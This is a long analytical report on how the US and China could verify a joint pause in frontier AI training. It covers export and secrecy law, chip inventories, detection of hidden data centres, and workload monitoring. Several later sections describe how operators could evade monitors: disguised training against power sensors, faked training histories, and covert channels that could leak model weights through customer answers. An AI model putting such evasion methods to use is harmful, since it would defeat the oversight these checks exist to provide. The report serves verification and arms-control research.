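The licensing rules were still a draft in mid-November, but since 16 October companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including sales and licences to foreigners. Showing a checkpoint to a foreign inspector isn't obviously a sale or a licence, but the ministry can add other cases, and its form covers exports made without a contract.

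A Chinese company may need official permission even to negotiate. When China restricted exports of some AI technologies in 2020, Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) reported that exporters of restricted technology needed a letter from the authorities before negotiating and a permit before transferring anything. If officials treat inspection evidence as an export, the Hangzhou developer would need their approval before discussing the details with its counterpart in San Francisco.

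State secrets are another obstacle. China's State Secrets Law covers scientific and technological matters as well as military ones, and companies need approval to share secrets with foreigners. If the Hangzhou developer also worked for the government, officials could close part of its data centre to inspectors, who would have no way to check whether the secrets were real. Inspectors would face the same problem with classified networks in the United States.

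Testing a finished model remotely is much simpler under Chinese rules, because the October proposal does not cover remote access through an application programming interface (API). Outside evaluators could measure what the Hangzhou developer's released model can do, but they wouldn't learn whether it was training a new one.

### Admitting inspectors

A San Francisco developer can let American evaluators into its offices, as Anthropic has promised to do, without making any agreement with a competitor. Admitting inspectors from China would be harder, because US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The June order went further by covering Anthropic's own foreign employees, so even inspectors from a neutral country might have needed licences.

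Whether a Chinese company could agree to inspections without its government's approval would depend partly on who sent the inspectors. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The rule might not cover a private auditor, but it probably would cover inspectors from the US Commerce Department, because the department enforces export controls.

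Recent cases suggest that Beijing is willing to block foreign inspections. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. The same month, China suspended periodic factory inspections by American certification bodies. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre, describes this in *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) as one of five countermeasures to US restrictions on Chinese goods such as drones and routers. A dispute unrelated to AI could likewise interrupt inspections in Hangzhou, even if both developers wanted them to continue.

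Despite similar legal limits, American regulators inspected the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, but only after the two countries' authorities reached an agreement in 2022.

### Dealing with a breach

If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Hangzhou after four months, the San Francisco developer could sue for breach of contract, but American courts do not enforce agreements that violate antitrust law. If it asked other American companies to refuse to do business with the violator, the group might face a new antitrust claim for organising a boycott. The developer's most practical response would be to restart its own training.

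Chinese authorities might force the Hangzhou developer to breach its commitment. They have shown that they can undo a private deal after both parties have signed it. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The deal was reversed after reviews by the Commerce Ministry and China's main planning agency. Beijing could use similar powers to stop the Hangzhou developer from sharing evidence it had promised to share.

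Chinese regulators also license AI services, so they could back a pause by refusing to approve new models. Developers could still train models privately, and Beijing would probably need a new rule or a direct instruction to stop them. The American government has no general law for stopping training either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licences, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains.

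### Three ways to make the commitment

The two developers could publish separate pledges, sign a contract, or follow an agreement between their governments. The differences are largest when somebody wants to leave:

| Form | US antitrust risk | Who could enforce it | What happens if a company changes its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | Low if each company decides alone | Nobody directly, although regulators or investors could act over false statements | It publishes a new policy |
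| Contract between companies | High | Courts in theory, but in practice each company by restarting | The other company restarts and probably can't recover its losses |
| Government agreement carried out through domestic law | Low if the law requires the pause | Each government, over its own companies | It must keep complying or face penalties |

Separate pledges are the quickest option for companies, but also the easiest to abandon. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, no outsider could hold it to the old policy. A contract adds legal risk but few obligations that a court would enforce.

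Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at a certain capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. A Chinese order could protect the Hangzhou developer too. In 2021 a US appeals court threw out a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C producers because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. But that took 16 years of litigation, so a clear American law would be much safer.

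Governments could also solve much of the evidence problem by issuing licences for inspections. China's October proposal would allow automatic approval for some joint research with foreigners and for work on international standards, and officials could add inspections. The Commerce Ministry says the controls are partly meant to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so an exception for a safety agreement would fit that purpose.

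But governments change their policies too. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the controls on model weights with a press release and an instruction to officials, a year and a half before it removed the controls from the regulations. If either government stopped enforcing a pause in the same way, the other could protest or withdraw, but it could not make foreign companies comply with the pause.

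The deal that ended the Anthropic order is the closest existing example of a company pledge backed by a government. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke these promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the detailed terms are secret and that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing controls and no right of appeal.

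Washington and Beijing could negotiate matching terms, and each could then make such a deal with its own developers. The companies would have no contract with each other, which should reduce the antitrust risk, and each would answer to a government that could punish it. But the governments would have to publish the terms, because the Hangzhou developer can't rely on a promise it isn't allowed to read.

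## Could inspectors find hidden chips and data centres?

Inspectors could probably account for most of the AI chips in the United States and China, and they would have a good chance of finding a secret data centre as big as those that train today's best models. But they could not rule out a hidden stock of tens of thousands of chips. Whether such a stock could wreck a pause depends on what a developer could do with so few chips.

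### Why count chips?

Chips are the hardest part of AI development to copy or conceal. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them quickly, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Frontier developers also need huge numbers of them. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

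*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips, starting at the factory. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 130 megawatts (MW), which is noticeable in one place, but a developer could split it between smaller sites. Those would be harder to pick out, because about 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 MW of capacity. Inspectors who know how many chips left the factory can work out how many are missing, even if they don't know where those chips are.

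*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concludes that finding existing undeclared chips would be harder for inspectors than monitoring declared chips or following new ones from the factory. If every new chip went to a monitored site, however, inspectors would have to find the old ones only once, at the start of the agreement, because a secret project could not get more chips.

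### How would an inventory work?

Inspectors would start with production and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million more to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

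The record of who holds a chip often ends after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

Declarations by owners would fill some of the gaps. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes one such scheme, in which the United States and China agree to slow down in 2029. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the inventory covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents by then. Chip factories and other suppliers also declare their sales, so inspectors can investigate any chip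 that a seller has listed but no buyer has declared.

Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared chips are where their owners say. They could do this by checking a sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips, each with a serial number, and 1% of them are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being in its place, so the chance that 300 checks find nothing wrong is

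0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. This chance depends heavily on the share of chips missing, but hardly at all on the size of the stock, as long as it is large. If only 0.1% of the chips were missing, 300 checks would find a gap 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

Real checks would be less reliable. If fakes fooled the inspectors half the time, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%. Honest owners would also be missing some listed chips, because chips fail and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, if the list were a year old, 300 checks would have a 74% chance of including at least one chip that an honest owner had replaced. A single missing chip would be a reason to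 ask for repair records, but it wouldn't prove cheating. Sampling also tests only the chips on the list, so it would never reveal one that nobody had declared.

### How mature and intrusive are the methods?

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

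| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Visiting the site | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video tours that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
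| Asking owners to send in random chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Checking location by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Background checks on buyers | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those background checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
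| Audits of the compute that cloud companies supply | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests, and assumed that the United States would be checking companies. In a joint pause, the Chinese or American government might itself cheat, and it could order every data centre in the country to give inspectors the same false account.

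On a site visit, inspectors compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the declared list. They should also check that the chips work, as a 2026 case shows. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly prepared non-working replicas of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors can verify a working chip's identity using a cryptographic key, which is much harder to forge than a sticker.

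Remote video is cheaper than on-site inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses tamper-resistant cameras to watch nuclear material. But AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a room that doesn't exist, so auditors would ask staff to do unexpected things, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

An inspector could also name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver the chip to, say, an embassy. It would be hard to bring the chip back from another country in that time. Data centres already swap out broken chips, so occasional requests would add little work.

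Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by measuring signal delay. A trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network can delay replies even from a nearby chip. Inspectors would therefore need servers near the declared sites.

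Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip-location software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own, which should appear first on its Blackwell chips. The "high" rating looks generous, since Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that owners could manipulate the delays or take control of a server. The method also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Huawei would have to build an equivalent into its own chips, and the Chinese government would have to trust keys that Nvidia, an American company, had installed in its chips.

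### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Even careful inspections of declared sites can miss a secret one. In the late 1980s the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider much broader information about each country. Inspectors looking for hidden chips and data centres would need similarly broad information.

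Satellite images are a good place to start because a government can take them without the other's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
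| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them would stand out. The AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centres in satellite images. It found all those in his sample above 10 MW and none below. This is only one study, and the sites were not disguised, but intelligence agencies may do better.

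Electricity records can help too, because data centres use power at a steady rate day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Inspectors would also need utility companies to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent.

Putting a data centre in an unusual place would not necessarily hide it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that satellites and ship tracking would be most likely to find an undersea site during construction and maintenance. They also think large training runs are poorly suited to places that are hard to reach. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A secret site on land would also need technicians, any of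 whom could reveal its existence.

That is why whistleblowers feature in several proposals. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper by MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development halted, considers a developer that spreads its chips over many small sites to avoid detection by satellite. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one for setup and maintenance. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network. But a dictatorship can make reporting very dangerous, and a smaller network would need fewer people.

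Purchases also leave traces. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement, trade and company records to follow restricted Nvidia chips to China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of these chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered risky, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. These methods can expose a smuggling route, but the numbers C4ADS found are tiny compared with estimates of total smuggling.

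### How large could a hidden project be?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if no one deliberately concealed them. Inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Even the low end of that range could do a lot of training. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the developer uses 40% of that capacity. In 90 days, at 86,400 seconds a day, they would perform

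10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP in China's draft export rules. Whether it would break a pause depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals, with training limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The hidden chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without Washington getting unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes the range in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal and that the United States carries out Plan A competently. Such small percentages can still mean a lot of chips, because the scenario assumes that the world will have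 far more compute by 2029. The median estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 18 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre today.

Estimates of how soon anyone would notice a secret project are harder to find than estimates of its size. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, even slow detection would be useful. At the minimum detection rate in Gan's game, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of uncovering a secret project within a year, but a 98% chance within ten.

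The estimate of a decade is much less certain than the 98.5%, because it depends on how good the secret project's algorithms are. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would stop the project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. Another replied that Plan A deals with this by letting the declared projects advance mainly through more compute, which a secret project can't copy. A pause would remove that protection because the declared projects would stop advancing, so a secret one might need much less than a decade to overtake them.

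### What is different about China?

Nobody outside China knows how much compute it has, which makes it hard to tell whether any is missing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites a ChinaTalk estimate that renting a million H100-equivalents abroad would increase China's access to compute by at least 80%, which implies that China has no more than 1.25 million at home. The two totals may be for different dates, but the difference between them is larger than Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China.

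Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them even if they don't intend to break a pause, because declaring them could expose suppliers and lead to American sanctions. Plan A therefore includes cash rewards and a legal amnesty for people who come forward. The US government would have to forgive years of violations to get an accurate inventory, which would be difficult for politicians who have called for tougher enforcement.

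Legal imports are easier to count. Nvidia has made about 250,000 of its H200 chips for China so far, according to the Institute for Progress, and its sales records show who ordered them. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that even licensed chips are hard to audit after they arrive. American officials would need Chinese permission to inspect them.

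Huawei's chips are a bigger problem because Western sales records don't cover them. An inventory would need production figures from Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers, and inspectors in their factories to check them. Until then, outsiders have only estimates like Epoch's, which are precise enough to show that China is well behind but not to detect a few tens of thousands of missing chips.

Chinese companies also rent chips outside China. The most widely reported figure is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's is about a million. Inspectors could count these chips without Beijing's help if Malaysia, Thailand and other host countries agreed, but finding out who is using them would be difficult. ChinaTalk therefore wants cloud companies to identify their customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits that would calculate each customer's total FLOP in the same way as the 90-day example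 above. Cloud companies would have to share their records, because a customer could otherwise stay below the limit at each company by splitting its computing between several.

### Could China find secret American sites?

Chinese inspectors would have some advantages. Epoch locates large data centres partly from permits and company documents, which are easier to obtain in the United States than in China. But the United States has much more to inspect, with roughly 75% of the world's AI compute according to the Institute for Progress. Based on Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide, a 1% gap in the American inventory would be about 150,000 chips, more than enough to fill Horinger. Most of the production and sales records also belong to companies in the United States or Taiwan, so Beijing would depend on Washington and its partners for access.

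Classified sites would be the main difficulty. The White House has approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Plan A's figures imply a price of about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $9 billion spent entirely on chips would buy about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

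China could probably find the buildings, and Nvidia's records could show how many chips the agencies had bought. But China could not count the chips inside to check that they were all there. Washington might ask to leave these sites out of the agreement, and Beijing would then want the same exemption. An exemption for 900,000 H100-equivalents would cover almost half of China's compute, by Epoch's estimate, so searching for a hidden 1% would achieve little.

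### Can anyone see AI development from outside?

If an agreement requires countries to declare every large data centre, an undeclared one is a violation whatever its chips are doing, so inspectors would only have to find it. Declared sites would need other kinds of checks. A common objection to verification, which Favaro and Clark share in part, is that AI development is invisible, unlike a missile. This is true of the work itself, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

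The objection is stronger for small sites, and it will grow stronger over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, while better chips fit more compute into each building. If training became ten times as efficient, 1,000 chips could do in 90 days what 10,000 do now, using about 1 MW of power and the kind of cooling a hotel uses. The two countries could delay this by restricting research into efficiency, but such research is much harder to inspect than a stock of chips.

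## Could inspectors check what declared chips are used for without learning secrets?

Inspectors could probably detect a large training run in a declared facility (a data centre that a party has reported and opened to agreed checks) without seeing the model. But researchers have tested the methods only on small numbers of chips and in simulations, and research by AI agents would be much harder to detect.

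Satellites can't show whether chips are training models or serving customers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. An operator could show what its chips were doing by handing over its weights, code and customers' data, but Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments would rather have no deal than reveal that much.

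### Turning a pause into checkable claims

"We have paused" is too vague to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article about the hardware engineering firm's work on verification equipment, gives examples of narrower claims. One is that a group of chips does only inference. Another is that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests. A pause could combine several rules of this kind:

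| Rule | What inspectors would have to find out |
|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of FLOP | Whether the chips are training, and how much compute each run has used |
| Only approved models may run | Which model produced the recorded answers |
| No large research experiments | What the work is for |

A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. The research restrictions are harder to check because the same calculation can serve a permitted or forbidden purpose.

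*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspectors' job into four parts: confirming that the operator's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that the declared chips do no other work, and that there are no hidden chips. A cheat would choose the part that is easiest to evade, so strong checks on three parts would not make up for a weak fourth. Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule can be easy to check and still allow dangerous models. For example, a model trained with slightly less compute than the limit could also be dangerous.

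### Three approaches and six layers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary kinds of verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The Safe AI Forum published the paper in November, and the paper's twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. In broad terms, oversight relies on people, such as auditors who read documents and question staff. Proof relies on evidence about a calculation that somebody else can check. Infrastructure relies on equipment, in the chips or around them, that records what the chips do. The approaches overlap because evidence about a calculation is only as reliable as the equipment that recorded it.

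AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China already require some self-reporting, but the United Nations brief says this doesn't remove the need for outside checks. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of such checks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into AI chips | Each chip records its own work and signs the record | The inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
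| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips do, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team might keep a secret |
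| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff might lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so using several would provide backup. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a forbidden project of that size would involve many potential whistleblowers. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will need to know about such a project.

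### One check from start to finish

Suppose the Hangzhou developer declares that one of its data centres only runs an approved model for customers. American inspectors could check this in five steps:

1. The developer records each request, the model's answer and the settings it used.
2. It computes a hash of each record and sends the hashes to the inspectors straight away. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same record always produces the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can work out the record from the hash.
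3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching records.
4. A small trusted cluster recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records, then runs the same requests through the approved model.
5. The cluster compares its answers with the recorded ones and reports only whether they match.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 0.1% of its records. As with sampling chips for an inventory, the total number of records has almost no effect on that chance.

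The developer's secrets are most at risk in the trusted cluster, which needs a copy of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest splitting control of the cluster. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, so that they could trust the result. The developer would control the room, block radio signals and check everything that left, so that it knew only the verdict got out.

Both countries would have trouble choosing chips for this cluster. To repeat work done on Huawei chips, American inspectors would need either Huawei chips, which they might not trust, or a version of the program that the developer had converted to run on American chips. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with work done on American chips, and US export rules also restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips.

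Even an honest developer's answers may not match exactly, because different chips and settings can round numbers differently. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether rounding could explain the differences or the developer must have used a different model or settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for fine-tuning, in which the customer repeats selected blocks of the calculation and allows for small numerical differences. A developer could try to cheat within that allowance, so inspectors would prefer calculations that give identical results every time. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

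To check a declared training run, the cluster would repeat the training between two checkpoints. A developer might fake a training history to hide what it had really done, so Baker and colleagues list further tests. For example, a model should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests, and a new way of faking the history might defeat them.

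Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need for a trusted cluster. They let a developer prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but producing them takes a lot of computing power. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts them with methods such as replaying checkpoints, which need little computing power but give only statistical assurance.

Repeating samples of the recorded work shows that it took place. Inspectors would need other evidence to know whether the chips also did work that the developer left out of the record.

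### Monitoring the network

One way to look for omissions is to record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, every data cable to the outside world passes through a gateway. Each message travels as small packets of data, and the gateway does three things to them:

- It overwrites parts of each packet's label that could carry a hidden message. It uses random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither controls them.
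- It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
- It computes hashes of the contents and sends only those to the inspectors.

The operator keeps the contents, and the inspectors can later demand a random sample for the trusted cluster to check. The sample might reveal outputs from the data centre that the declared work would not have produced.

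Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables and give the operator and the inspectors each a copy of the traffic, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The operator can check that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the gateway treats packets as agreed.

The gateway can't monitor what happens inside the data centre, so an operator could still train a forbidden model there. The operator would struggle to move the model out, but might not need to, because AI agents could use it on site and send out only short results. Answers sent to customers could also carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a one-terabyte model could leak out this way in under three days in the worst case, where the whole data centre serves customers and the operator controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would greatly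 reduce this risk.

Taps between the chips would reveal more, but they are harder to build. A single connection can carry enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, according to Baker and colleagues, so the taps could keep only samples. The fastest connections between chips are also proprietary. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from the captured data that the chips ran only the declared program.

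The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packets at full speed, so the simulation's low speed may not be a fundamental limit. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

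### Using functions built into the chips

AI chips could also produce records of their own work. Baker and colleagues' version starts with secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved digital signature. That software would log the chip's work and sign a certificate with a secret key stored in the chip. A certificate might record that a certain model came from certain code and data. The chip would also count the certificates it had issued, so the operator could not delete one without detection.

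A related function, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a protected part of a chip, where only a program they have both approved can use it. Inspectors could test a model there without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see their questions. Nvidia's recent chips have this function, and Huawei has worked on its own version. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted Confidential Computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks it already works on a limited scale when the information is not very sensitive. Extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data centre security.

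The weak point is the security of the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such functions in 2024 alone. A government could also order a chip company to help it cheat, and ordinary security measures usually assume that the manufacturer is honest. Engineers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per chip, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

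Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work, or to stop unless they regularly received permission to continue. That would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but it could also let one country disable another's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore mention requiring several parties to approve any such action. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one family of these designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, as still at an early stage.

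### Can electricity use reveal training?

Sensors outside the chips are easier to add to existing data centres, and they have produced the most encouraging test results so far. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so their power use rises and falls at regular intervals. The pattern is less regular when chips are serving customers.

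Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current of one Nvidia H200 chip and used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 labelled records from sensors already built into chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. Inspectors may never get a sensor on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

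| Method | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensor with labelled examples | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection in the hardest cases, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Sensors built into chips | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detection in the worst case |
| Current sensor that knows only permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | At least 99.9% of samples flagged, and all 188 hidden episodes found |
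| Meter for a whole data centre | Simulation only | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | At least 87% of day-long runs detected |

Kimpson's monitor usually raised the alarm within about three seconds and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the model was tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise in response to the monitor. The monitor also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If inspectors accidentally leave out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they will notice. But if the operator slips training into the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

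A 1% false alarm rate per five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day for a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test reduces the rate to 0.1% per test. Running it every day at the roughly 500 data centres with more than 10 MW of capacity would still produce a false alarm about every two days, so inspectors would need a way to follow up. In small-scale experiments, an operator that used the most effective disguise needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

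A power meter can't distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, such as a small update that fixes a safety problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that the line between training and inference may stop being useful as models gain more of their ability from compute used while answering. A power meter would also miss research by AI agents, which is mostly inference.

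### Could inspectors check research?

Many ideas that improve AI take very little compute to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The data centres that satellites can reliably find are more than a thousand times larger. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers still need a lot of compute to find out which are worth using.

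Scher therefore recommends checking the code of large training runs for new methods. A secret laboratory might still invent them, but its country could not use them in declared data centres without risking detection. An automated reviewer could compare the code with methods known before the pause and report only suspected violations.

Of the paper's 28 measures, several would apply to AI companies' staff. These include interviews, resident auditors, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for research that advances the frontier of AI, so monitoring them is conceivable. Making this research a crime might reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, although Scher calls this figure speculative.

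AI agents make these measures less effective because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent without telling more people. Inspectors could require software that searches requests and answers for signs of AI research. Companies already use similar software to catch other kinds of misuse, so extending it to detect AI research should be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the software covers every chip would be much harder. The software would also have to read customers' conversations, so companies would want it to report only suspected violations.

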